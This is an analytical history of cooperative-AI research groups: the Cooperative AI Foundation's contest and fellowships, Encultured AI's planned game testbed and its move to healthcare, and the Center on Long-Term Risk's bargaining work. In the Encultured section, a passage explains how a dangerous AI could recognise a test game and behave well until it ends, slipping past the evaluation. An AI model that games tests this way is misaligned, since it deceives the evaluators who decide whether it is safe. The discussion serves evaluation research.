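According to the foundation's accounts, 197 people took part and made 878 submissions, 15 of which beat the best baseline agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* explains that the 878 were attempts, mostly made while teams were still improving their agents. The 15 were among the 25 teams that entered the final evaluation, so the success rate was 15 in 25 rather than 15 in 878.

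Beating the baseline, a simple "rational agent" supplied for comparison, was also less impressive than it sounds. After allowing for chance, Smith and colleagues found that only five entries were clearly better than it. The organisers ranked agents by Elo rating, the system used in chess, and the leader finished the first stage 111 points ahead of the baseline. On the usual chess scale, it would be expected to win about 65% of matches against the baseline.

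The best agents then played each other in a final. The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, had come fourth in the first stage, and the first-stage leader came last of six, behind the baseline.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Agents did worst when they had to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage bad behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done much better in the practice settings, so the teams may have fitted their designs too closely to those settings. Agents also lost track of their goals, and the model sometimes produced nothing relevant.

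Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current models. Some of the failures should have disappeared as models improved, because a more capable model is less likely to lose track of its task. But greater ability does not prevent every failure. The newer models in *CoopEval* understood the games well and defected because defecting gave them a higher payoff. A contest between today's agents might have fewer mistakes but more deliberate defection.

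Ranking agents against each other creates another problem. Even in a contest meant to reward cooperation, an agent can move up the table by turning down a deal that would have helped it a little and a rival more. The foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published in July 2026, gives advice on avoiding this.

The organisers mainly wanted to build a community of researchers, and at least one entrant stayed in it. Akash Kundu took part in 2024, went on to a fellowship in Cape Town that the foundation helped fund, and then co-led a study with Tewolde.

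### The report on multi-agent risks and the EU code

The foundation's best-known publication is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The foundation did most of the work on the report in 2024 and published it in February 2025. The report divides failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The foundation wanted it to be a reference for both policymakers and researchers, and to explain why these risks differ from those of a single system.

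At least ten of the report's 44 authors held grants or fellowships from the foundation. This is not surprising in a small field, and it may have improved the report, since they know the subject. But it makes the long author list weaker evidence of outside support than it looks.

The same is true of some of the ways others have used the report. Tewolde and colleagues cited it as a reason for building *CoopEval*, and described their benchmark as progress on the conflict research that the report had called for. Conitzer is an author of both. Smith and colleagues also cited the report, and their paper shares several authors with it, including Lewis Hammond, who led the report. These citations show that people close to the foundation found the report useful for planning their own work. Its use by a company or government to decide what to test would be much better evidence.

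In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined the consultation on the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It presented a short version of the draft report and took part in the working groups on classifying and reducing risks. The foundation says later drafts of the code included most of the additions on multi-agent risk that it had proposed for the list of risks.

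This is the foundation's most specific claim of policy influence, but its accounts do not quote the additions or say which drafts included them. The trustees signed those accounts on 29 July 2025, nearly three weeks after the final code came out, yet they claimed success only in "subsequent iterations", which does not establish that the wording survived into the final version. Many other organisations also took part in the consultation, and some may have asked for the same changes. Even if the wording survived, it would matter mainly if it led companies to test how their models behave towards other AI systems.

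The foundation has since done more policy work. It paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute 373,000 kronor, or about £29,000, to study what interacting AI agents could mean for international security and to raise the subject with diplomats. In September 2026 the foundation published a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI. That month it also held a seminar on the subject and listed Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as a speaker.

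### Students and fellows

| Programme | Participants | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowship, 2025 | 16 | 150 or 177 |
| PhD fellowship, 2026 | 14 | 240 |
| Summer school, 2024 (California) | 46 | Not given |
| Summer school, 2025 (England) | Over 65 | Not given |
| Summer school, 2026 (Toronto) | 45 | Not given |
| Cape Town fellowship, 2026 | 10 | About 1,000 |

In its accounts, the foundation reported 150 applications for the first round of PhD fellowships, but it gave the figure as 177 in *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. A year later, *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* described 240 applications as a 35% increase, which fits 177 but not 150. If 177 is correct, the success rate fell from 9% to 6%.

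Only some of the fellows receive money to live on. In the first year, eight of the 16 were "scholars" with full funding, and the other eight received benefits such as support for research costs. In 2026, scholars could get up to $40,000 a year for three years. The foundation said these scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which would mean two or three people.

Many of the first fellows were already in the field. Seven of the 16 worked for the foundation, including its research engineer, or had a supervisor it had funded. The fellowship may have made their work easier without changing what they worked on. In 2026 only three of the 14 fellows had such a connection, so the programme seems to be reaching new people.

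The summer schools are for people at an earlier stage, mostly students who have just started a doctorate or hope to. They last four or five days, with talks, posters and group projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) reported the school's largest attendance up to then. According to the foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), a plan for safe Pareto improvements in bargaining won the prize for best project. Three of the four winners were PhD fellows, two from the 2026 group and one from the 2025 group.

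The foundation also runs retreats for senior researchers, and 38 people attended the 2024 retreat. The foundation spent £249,931 on events that year. Even if all of that went on the summer school and the retreat, the cost was about £3,000 per attendee.

The Cape Town fellowship was the hardest to get into, with an acceptance rate of around one in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. AI Safety South Africa ran the three-month programme, which ended in April 2026, and the foundation shared the cost with several other funders. Fellows came from eight countries and had mentors from DeepMind and several universities.

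Kundu studied there whether AI systems might cooperate because they are alike. If two agents always make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both defect, and both do better if they cooperate. The similarity need not be perfect. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a partner copies an agent's choice with probability *b* and otherwise cooperates. The agent gets 2 by cooperating and an average of 3 − 2*b* by defecting, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a general theory of this kind, in which zero similarity gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium and near-perfect similarity leads to the best outcome for everyone among those where all act alike.

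The experiments were less encouraging. Tewolde reported that language models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, but it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was arbitrary. The models also tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. Anyone able to fake a similarity score could exploit an agent that trusts such scores too easily. This useful warning came within months of the fellowship's end.

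The foundation has also paid for people to join other organisations' training programmes. It spent $34,147 on two scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Jinyeop Song worked on measuring how much power language-model agents acquire. Zora Che studied how well models can judge their own knowledge and that of others, and became one of the first PhD fellows.

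### How the foundation judges itself

The foundation acknowledges that it can show little so far. Tilli (2025) explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the foundation's work typically takes years to have a measurable effect, so the report mostly covered activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. Many grants had not yet finished. The Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation, for example, runs until 2027.

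For now, the foundation relies heavily on surveys of people who attended its events. After the 2024 summer school, 74% said they were more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most people at that year's retreat said it had led to new projects or collaborations. But people are likely to feel motivated after a free week with others who share their interests, and many were already planning such a career. Data on what they were doing two or three years later would be more informative.

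The research itself is better evidence. The Carnegie Mellon lab has produced theory and experiments that other people can check and build on, and the contest left a set of tests they can run. The case would be stronger if people with no link to the foundation used this work, for example if an AI company ran *CoopEval* on a new model before release and changed the model because of the result.

The foundation could also find out how much difference its fellowships make by following the strong applicants it didn't choose. In the first year it judged about 30% of applications to be relevant and of high quality, or roughly 45 people if there were 150 applicants, and it chose 16. If most of the fellows but few of the other 29 or so are working on cooperative AI in 2029, the fellowship probably mattered, although the fellows may have been stronger candidates to begin with. If most of the others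 are also working in the field without the foundation's help, it probably changed little. The foundation already has their names and could start by emailing them once a year.

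## What was Encultured AI's video game for, and why did the company turn to healthcare?

Encultured AI planned a video game in which members of the public would play alongside experimental AI systems, so researchers could see how those systems treated people before anyone used them in the real world. There is no sign that the company released the game, and by August 2024 it had moved into healthcare.

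Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda, has been Encultured AI's chief executive since 2021 and has worked there full-time since spring 2022, according to the copy of his homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*. In 2022 he named one co-founder, Nick Hay, who had co-written a paper on what AI designers could learn from the emotions that mammals share. By 2024 he also listed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, as a co-founder. For the game, they had Brandon Reinhart, who had started at Epic Games in 1998 and later spent 12 years at Valve, working on Team Fortress 2 and Dota 2.

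The company's stated mission was to develop technology that helps humanity and other sentient life survive and flourish. This was broad enough to cover both video games and healthcare, so the company did not need a new mission when it changed business.

### The tests it wanted to make possible

Encultured AI explained its plan in three posts between 8 and 18 August 2022. In the first, Critch and Hay wrote that they wanted to make new safety benchmarks possible. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems. They sorted the subjects by how much attention each got from AI researchers concerned with human extinction.

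| Attention so far | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Growing | Honesty and reliability; learning what people want; understanding how AI systems work inside; coping with unfamiliar situations |
| Beginning | Cooperation between people and AI systems, without harmful collusion among the AI systems; people with different values sharing control of one system |
| Little or none | Caring for living things, which have soft bodies, boundaries and flaws; learning a human culture |

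Cooperative AI was in the middle row. Critch and Hay thought technical work on cooperation aimed at preventing extinction had so far done little more than name open problems, as the three agendas did. They hoped their platform would eventually serve all three rows and expected more and more researchers to need such a platform over the next decade or so.

The bottom row gives Critch and Hay's reasons for wanting a simulated physical world. Much of their reasoning relied on the idea of a boundary, such as a cell membrane, the wall of a house, a national border or a taboo subject. They believed that many attempts to limit the harm AI does could be restated as respect for boundaries, and that some of the same principles apply to cells, animals and countries. Their main evidence came from the biologist Michael Levin, who studies the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange signals. By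 their account, opening or closing these channels can make cells with cancer genes behave normally, or make healthy cells form tumours, without changing the genes.

That result about tissue is striking, but it does little to show that an AI could tell when to leave someone's property alone. Critch and Hay also cited videos of people living among lions and bees, as illustrations rather than strong evidence. A game would have been a fairly cheap way to test whether the idea applied to AI.

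Culture mattered to them because people, especially children, pick up many of their values from those around them. They wanted to try out AI systems in simplified human-like cultures, and to watch for systems that change a culture for the worse simply by taking part in it.

They decided to build a physics engine first, the software that calculates how simulated objects move and collide. This suited their interest in soft bodies, but it was a slow way to start. One reader suggested beginning with a text-based game, which would have been much quicker to build and easier to connect to language models. DeepMind's Concordia later took that approach.

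### From paid testers to paying players

Some of these tests could have used simulated people. But whether an AI can adopt someone else's values is a more interesting question when the other person is real, so Encultured AI needed a lot of human participants. The founders first thought of paying them, and wanted the work to be pleasant, partly for the workers' sake and partly because people will do pleasant work for less money. They then considered offering a service that people would want anyway, and compared six kinds.

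| Service | Could the company grow safely? | Source of data | Unthreatening to rival countries? | Allows tests of physical help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Perhaps | Poor | Yes | Yes |
| Social media | Perhaps | Good | Not really | No |
| Education | With more difficulty | Good | Not really | No |
| Therapy | Perhaps | Hard to use | Unclear | No |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to use | Yes | Yes |
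| Video games | Yes | Good | Potentially | Yes, in simulation |

In the first column, "safely" means that the company could follow the market and still end up doing what its founders wanted. Education did badly because parents and governments pay for it while children and students use it, so a company could satisfy the buyers without serving the users. The third column covers whether one country's progress would alarm another. The founders thought better farming would not, but that better teaching software might look like a propaganda tool.

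Encultured AI's founders nearly chose healthcare instead of video games. They cared about the field, and an AI that controlled an artificial limb, for instance, would have to help a real body. They chose games because privacy rules make medical data hard to get, whereas players could agree to experiments as part of the game. Players would also pay only for what they enjoyed.

### How a test might have worked

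In its announcement of 18 August, Encultured AI treated this enjoyment as a measure of safety. If a new AI joined the game and spoiled it for everyone, it argued, that would be a good reason not to let the AI act on its own in the real world. The AI might spoil the game openly, by wrecking what players had built, or subtly, by changing the players' culture in ways they disliked. The founders hoped to one day challenge the leading AI laboratories to have their systems play "in a way that humans end up endorsing".

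Encultured AI published no rules for the game, so the details of this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory has an AI helper that can build, trade and talk. The game has 40 villages of 50 players each, and the players know that experiments take place. Researchers pick 20 villages at random and put a copy of the helper in each.

In one village, a few players have spent weeks on a walled garden. The helper works out that a road through it would cut delivery times by a third. It asks the busiest traders, who like the idea, and knocks the wall down overnight. Trade grows, and the gardeners stop logging in. Similar things happen in other villages with a helper. After a month, 45% of players in those villages are still playing, compared with 60% in villages without one.

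The researchers have to compare villages rather than treat the players as two groups of 1,000 independent people, because when one player leaves, their friends often follow. If nearly all of the 20 villages with a helper lost more players than nearly all of the 20 without one, the difference is probably not due to chance. The researchers then read the logs and interview people who left, and find that the helper consults whoever is easiest to reach and overrides everyone else. The laboratory changes the helper and tries again.

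Such a test could catch a fault that a single-user test would miss, since everyone the helper asked was satisfied. It also involves people who have their own plans and can get annoyed, whereas DeepMind's Melting Pot, which already existed, scored AI agents mainly on how they played with other AI agents.

An AI could fail the test without being dangerous. A chess program that never loses, for example, is no fun to play against but is harmless. The founders allowed for this by claiming only that an AI that ruined the game "probably" should not operate freely. They said less about what a pass would show, and readers questioned them on that point.

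### What readers objected to

The posts appeared on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and readers raised most of the obvious problems within days or weeks.

| Objection | Reply in the discussion |
|---|---|
| An AI that knows it is in a game may behave differently | Another reader agreed; no answer from the company |
| Good behaviour in a game may not carry over to more powerful AI | None |
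| Nobody has explained what players do or why it is fun | Others pointed to Reinhart's experience; nobody described the game |
| Games companies profit from addiction | None |
| It would be easier to adapt an existing game | No answer from the company |
| Who decides when profit and safety conflict? | None |

The most damaging objection is that an AI could recognise the game. Anyone could join, and the players would know about the experiments, so a capable AI could easily find out that it was in the game. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI systems submitted are dangerous. If none of them recognises the game, it might catch 18 of those 20 and wrongly fail 8 of the 80 safe ones. Then 74 systems pass, and 2 of them (under 3%) are dangerous. But if the dangerous systems all recognise the game and behave well until it ends, 92 systems pass and 20 of them (22%) are dangerous, which is slightly worse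 than the 20% before the test. The Carnegie Mellon research on simulating other players has the same weakness.

The reader who raised this also saw no easy fix. The secret might be kept if only a handful of experts played, but they would produce too little data. Opening the game to thousands of strangers would produce plenty of data but also give the AI many people to manipulate. A second reader suggested putting only well-vetted systems in the public game and testing new ones under tight security. This would have been safer, but it would have given up much of the game's original purpose, which was to let the public try out experimental AI.

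Another reader asked whether passing such a test would have anything to do with "scalable" alignment, meaning methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable. It might not, but the game could still have been worth building to catch cruder faults that involve no deception, like the helper's habit of asking only the busiest traders.

A reader's comment about addiction under Encultured AI's second post bears on the claim that the company could safely follow the market. If the helper handed out prizes at random, like a slot machine, 75% of players might still be playing after a month. The game would be a success by playing time but might be a failure by what people "end up endorsing", because many would wish they had played less. Only playing time brings in money. That is why it mattered that a reader of the company's announcement on the EA Forum asked about its board, its investors and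 any safeguards against conflicts between financial and public goals. The company did not answer there.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how a public benefit corporation balances its mission against profit, but Critch and Hay did publish some principles for the game. They would allow violence only alongside rewards for avoiding it, for example, and would make sure that no character could consciously suffer. They also promised to keep the game useful for experiments however it developed.

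### The 80% forecast

The most pointed criticism came from someone who had tried for years to make games and failed. This reader found plenty about AI on the company's website, but nothing about the game and no vacancy for a game designer. They thought there was about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by how hard the work was and how unprepared they were, and would give up within a year. They advised the company to build AI for existing studios in return for permission to run experiments in the studios' games.

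Others replied that Reinhart was on the team and that Critch had succeeded with several earlier projects. The forecaster admitted overlooking Reinhart's involvement but still had no idea what the game was about. A designer of games that mix cooperation and conflict added that experience in established genres can be a poor guide to new ones, because so much of the design has to start from scratch. That seems right, and it applies to Reinhart's experience too. Team Fortress 2 has two teams trying to beat each other, whereas this game had to be fun for people who disagreed about what to build.

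On the EA Forum, a reader asked why the company did not start by adding an AI to Minecraft or Terraria, which already had players. This would have tested the safety idea without the company also having to create a hit game. The company would have had less control over the physics and the data, but it could have learnt within months whether experiments with players were useful to researchers.

The forecaster's pessimism about the game was justified, but it is unclear whether the forecast was right about when and why the founders would give up. It covered the year to August 2023. The company was probably still working on the game that spring, since the start-up database VCBacked dates its last funding round to March 2023 and describes it as a video game company. By 1 August 2024, a LessWrong reader was calling it a health-tech company. The founders could therefore have given up before or after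 the forecast's year ended. The forecast also said the reason would be shock at the difficulty, and the founders have not said whether that was why they stopped.

Another reader had given the company a 90% chance of failing, though perhaps in a useful way. This reader expected trouble from AI systems that develop hidden goals, and doubted that an AI far more capable than people would care about human culture. Critch replied only to correct the reader's impression that he had founded the company alone. There is no sign that the project reached the stage at which hidden goals could have made it fail, so its end is not evidence for or against the reader's argument about them.

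### What a patient could buy

The healthcare business has used several names. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* told people they might have come from an advertisement for HealthcareAgents or BayesMed, or less often for CureWith, HealthyWith, HealWith or MedThrough. The company described these as service names it was experimenting with, so BayesMed may have been another name for the same service rather than a separate product. Through the form, the company offered to help patients as an advocate and to support clinicians, mostly in the United States.

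When a reader asked in 2024 what the company did, Critch said that patients could hire it to gather their medical records in one place, research a question about their health and prepare them for a doctor's appointment. For example, someone with joint pain and records at four clinics might ask whether two of their drugs could be causing the pain, and take a page of questions to their next appointment. Patients could then delete their data or come back with another question. Staff built and used AI tools as they worked, but did not train AI on sensitive patient data. Critch compared the company to PicnicHealth, which also collects records but uses them to match patients with clinical trials.

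This service could be useful, particularly for people with complicated illnesses and little time, but it is not a testbed. The company had rejected healthcare in 2022 because medical data was hard to get. By 2024 it had entered healthcare without solving that problem, by choosing a business that did not need to train AI on the data. It also dropped outside researchers and safety experiments, its original reason for wanting users, which was a bigger change than moving from games to medicine. Neither the form nor Critch's description mentions them.

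### Critch's argument for healthcare

Critch gave his reasons in October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the work people do, to arrive soon, with a 20% chance in 2025 and an 80% chance before the end of 2029. He thought humanity had a 15% chance of surviving what followed.

| Outcome | Chance | When it would probably become unavoidable | When the last people would then die |
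|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after losing control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
| Extinction through "industrial dehumanization" | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | | |

On these figures, humanity has a 65% chance of keeping control of the first AGI systems, but the second danger still kills everyone in 77% of those cases (50 out of 65). Solving the problem that most safety researchers work on would therefore leave humanity with less than a one in four chance of survival.

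These numbers are Critch's personal judgements, not the output of a model. He based the AGI forecast on his years of AI research and on private forecasting practice since 2010, and said he did not expect debate to change it. But he said he would like people to prove the extinction figures wrong by acting on them.

The second danger arises from ordinary business. Critch divided the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, and industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Once AI can run the whole first group, it can keep going without human workers or customers. It could then grow at people's expense until pollution, war or a shortage of resources killed them.

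All of this could happen even with obedient AI, because it would also help people who go along with it. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to do so, an attitude he called successionism because it accepts machines as humanity's successors. Some would be selfish or short-sighted. Others would dislike humanity, think of AI systems as its children or be in love with one. The deadlocked negotiators at the start of this history are a much smaller example of the same kind of problem.

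A small minority could matter if its businesses grew faster than everyone else's. Suppose successionists own 5% of the economy, and their businesses grow by 30% a year because they spend nothing on keeping people comfortable, while the rest grows by 10%. They would own half the economy after about 18 years. That is a long time for everyone else to notice and pass laws, so the argument depends on everyone else failing to act.

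Critch thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey, and people who say in conversation that humanity should make way for machines may not act on that view when running a company. Even so, someone who has met several such developers has more reason to take the idea seriously than someone who has met none.

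Critch's remedy was to make the industries that serve people rich and politically strong. A healthcare company needs living customers, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He wanted humanity to bend regulators to its own interests, the way industries do. He also thought that products persuade people better than reports do. For example, he believed ChatGPT had done more to make policymakers aware of AI than all earlier papers and briefings on the subject.

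He chose healthcare from among these industries partly because, as he and Hay had argued in 2022, countries do not much fear each other's medicine, and an AI that looks after a patient has to respect that person's body and choices. He added that informed consent is a practical version of the alignment problem, and that ideas about health might apply to communities and countries as well as to cells. He hoped to begin life-extension research between 2027 and 2030. He would also be glad to have helped some patients even if humanity later died out.

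### How readers answered him

One reader doubted that the two dangers were separate, because an AI powerful enough to push people out of the economy could probably kill them much faster by other means. Critch replied that the 35% included every extinction that follows a loss of control, even one that happens through industry, and that the 50% covered only the remaining cases. He agreed that extinction by 2035 would most likely come from a loss of control. He clarified the arithmetic but did not show that the slower route deserved as much as 50%.

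The same reader asked how people could keep bending the rules in their favour if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that they had to keep some power to survive. He saw healthcare as one place where people still had influence, because they are its final customers.

This answer exposes a gap in the plan, because customers have influence only while they have money. If AI does all the work, most people's income will depend on what they own and what governments give them, and a better service for patients would change neither. Without paying patients, the healthcare industry would shrink however well it had used AI beforehand. The plan needs laws on ownership or taxation at least as much as it needs good companies, although Critch could reply that rich companies with human customers would be the ones to lobby for such laws.

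Another reader thought Critch had misjudged the obstacle. This reader argued that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power, so the hard part would be getting them to agree that it was coming and on what to do about it. On this view, AI tools that help people reason and reach agreement would be a better investment than healthcare. A third reader pointed out that machines need maintenance too, and that anything specific to humans would soon be a tiny part of an economy that machines could expand at will.

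One more small company could hardly change the healthcare industry's political weight, because Americans spend roughly $5 trillion a year on healthcare and the industry already lobbies hard. Critch presented his business as one of several bets and mainly urged other people to start companies like it, so his essay is better read as a call for a movement than as a forecast of what HealthcareAgents would achieve. A later commenter wrote that they still did not believe the theory and doubted that it had convinced anyone.

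### What became of the game?

In his essay, Critch described healthcare as the latest step in a long effort. He began with open-source game theory, which studies agents that can read each other's code, then moved on to video games "tailored to include caretaking relationships", and then to healthcare in the real economy. He wrote that it took him until about 2021 to see that he should be building businesses that grow by helping people.

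This is a plausible account of what the projects have in common, and the 2022 comparison of industries supports it, since healthcare was already the runner-up. It does not explain why the company stopped developing the game. Critch held much the same views about healthcare in August 2022 and chose games anyway, so something must have changed. The company may have run short of money, the game may have been too hard to design, or the release of ChatGPT about three months after the announcement may have changed the founders' minds about what to build. The public record does not favour any of these explanations over the others.

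In 2024 a reader of Encultured AI's announcement asked Critch for a post-mortem, to learn whether another team should take up the idea or even the company's designs and prototypes. Nobody has answered the request there, and the company does not appear to have published an account anywhere else. It is unclear how far the prototype got.

Encultured's silence about what went wrong deprives other researchers of useful lessons. In the same summer, readers discussing how to run experiments with many AI agents suggested using a video game that already had players, and one of them noticed that they had reinvented Encultured's plan. A few pages on the failure would have let them learn whether the obstacle was the physics engine, the players or the idea itself. A company has less reason than a charity to publish such an account, particularly if its investors are still waiting for a return. But Encultured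 had described itself as a scientific platform for others, and had asked people not to judge it by whether it saved the world. It has nothing public to show for its more modest aims of making a successful game and providing a place for experiments.

### Money, staff and the business in 2026

According to the VCBacked database, Encultured raised a total of $4.1 million. The figure may be incomplete because it doesn't come from the company or an official filing. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, $4.1 million would pay for ten people for about two years, which is very little for an online game with its own physics engine.

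The number of employees is unknown. Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch*, an undated contributor page, calls Encultured AI a small video game company. An undated application form from the company invited people to apply for "various Game Developer positions", so it at some point tried to expand the team. LessWrong's page on Encultured AI, last edited in December 2024, still gave the platform for safety experiments as the company's main strategy, months after readers had noticed the move to healthcare.

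The company seems to have still been active in 2026, when its chief executive still listed it as his full-time job. The copy of Critch's homepage at Longterm Wiki, dated 30 April 2026, gives the business three names: Encultured AI, HealthcareAgents and theMultiplicity.ai. G2's *theMultiplicity.ai* describes the third as a website where users can put one question to models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and get their answers with a summary of where they agree and disagree. Users can also have the models rank options or estimate a number. According to Gleanmark's *MULTIPLICITY Trademark*, Encultured AI applied to register the name on 15 August 2025, for uses including software that compares the output of AI models.

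This product uses several AI systems and could help people notice when one of them is wrong. But agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learnt from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. According to the published description, the models advise one person rather than bargain for different owners, so the product does little for the mixed-motive problems that Critch had written about in 2020.

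The cheapest paid plan costs $5 a month. At that price, the company would need more than 3,300 subscribers to pay for one employee at $200,000 a year, not counting what it pays AI companies for their models' answers.

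## How did the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on conflict between AI systems change?

The Center on Long-Term Risk worked on mixed-motive problems for much longer than Encultured AI did. Conflict between AI systems was its main subject from 2020, and its researchers developed an unusual idea for making it less destructive. But since 2025, most of them have studied how a single language model can acquire malicious traits, and only one or two still work mainly on bargaining.

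### Why conflict matters to people worried about suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in its review of 2022 that the worst s-risks would most likely involve transformative AI. An AI system with some unrelated goal may be dangerous, but it has little to gain from making anyone suffer unless it is threatening another system. The most effective threat is to do whatever the victim most wants to prevent, and if the victim cares about people, that may mean hurting people. The threatener would rather the victim gave in, but if it has committed to carrying out the threat and the victim has committed to ignoring it, the suffering happens anyway.

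Advanced AI may be good at making commitments, for example by handing over to a successor with fixed instructions that others can check. Two AIs could then commit to incompatible demands before either saw what the other had done, like the drivers in the game of Chicken. An AI could promise to back down if the demands conflicted, but the Center on Long-Term Risk warned in its 2026 agenda on bargaining that a rival that knew of the promise might exploit it by demanding more.

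The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* made cooperation and conflict its first focus. The center planned to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners", using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its second focus was malevolence, including how AI systems might acquire the goal of creating suffering. The center had the equivalent of about ten full-time staff and hoped to raise $550,000 for 2021, or $1.5 million if donors were generous.

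### Agents that are fair in different ways

The best-known result of that plan concerns agents that all try to be fair but disagree about what is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) used a game in which two players want to go to the same concert. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
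|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The Bach concert gives the players a larger total payoff, 5 against 4. The Stravinsky concert gives them 2 each, so the worse-off player gets more than the 1 they would get at Bach. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three standards are impartial, since none depends on which player is which. But if player 1's agent aims for the largest total and player 2's aims for equality, they go to different concerts and get nothing.

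Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. Two, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The others were a repeated version of the concert game and a new version of the coin game. In the new coin game, the players must move onto some coins together to collect them, and one player gains more from these shared coins than the other. The players' combined reward is highest if both always go for the shared coins. An agent that dislikes inequality would sometimes let the worse-off player take an extra coin for itself.

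The experiment then paired agents that had trained separately, as rival companies' systems would have. They generally still cooperated in the games with one obvious way to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if they did not.

The table shows the scores in the new coin game for agents that cooperate until they detect cheating and then punish it. A score of 0 means complete failure, and 1 is the best possible result by one standard or the other.

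| Player 1's standard | Player 2's standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | Largest total | 0.82 |
| Equality | Equality | 0.95 |
| Largest total | Equality | 0.12 |
| Equality | Largest total | 0.92 |
| Largest total | Accepts either | 0.69 |
| Accepts either | Equality | 0.91 |
| Accepts either | Accepts either | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mismatched pairings, probably because a fight starts only when the worse-off player takes extra coins and the other treats this as cheating. If the better-off player is willing to give up extra coins but the other never takes them, no fight starts.

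Stastny and colleagues' remedy is an agent that accepts either standard. Before punishing an opponent, it checks whether the opponent is merely following the other standard. If so, it picks a standard again at random from its list. One such agent was enough to raise the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. In the concert game, if player 1 accepts either standard and player 2 insists on equality, they end up at Stravinsky, and player 1 gets 2 instead of 4. Each company therefore has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents fail to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues showed that better programming cannot fully remove this trade-off. When two agents follow equilibrium strategies based on different standards, neither can earn more than it would under the standard that suits it less. An agent designed to do better than this against many kinds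 of opponent can be exploited.

The experiments illustrate the problem but don't show how common it would be. Each agent knew the other's payoffs, which real negotiators usually hide, and the flexible agents chose between two standards the researchers had written. The researchers also discarded some training runs, such as those in which an agent meant to maximise the total payoff learnt to play for equality. Modern language models could at least discuss which standard to use, which Stastny and colleagues suggested trying. But a company that profits from its model's stubbornness could tell the model not to be persuaded.

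According to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk published twelve research reports in 2021, including a paper on cooperative AI that two NeurIPS workshops accepted.

### A war without an army

Safe Pareto improvements avoid the question of what is fair. The parties bargain as hard as before but agree in advance to replace the worst outcome with a harmless one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016 while working at the centre. He later moved to Carnegie Mellon and is now assistant director of Vincent Conitzer's lab there.

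In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagined two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each government appoints a commission of experts, which decides whether to demand the desert or cede it, and whether to raise an army. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, gaining 5 points while the other loses 5. Both commissions therefore raise armies, whatever they decide about the desert. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war and each loses 3 points.

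Under the proposed agreement, both governments forbid their commissions from raising an army. If both commissions demand the desert without armies, there is no war and each country gets 1. But the governments tell the commissions to treat this outcome as being as bad as war. The table gives country A's payoff first.

| What the commissions decide | Default, with armies | Under the agreement | What the commissions must assume |
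|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only A demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last column is the same as the first column of payoffs, so the commissions face the same choice as before and should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, each country is now better off by 4, and otherwise nothing changes. Neither country can end up worse off, and nobody has to estimate how likely war was.

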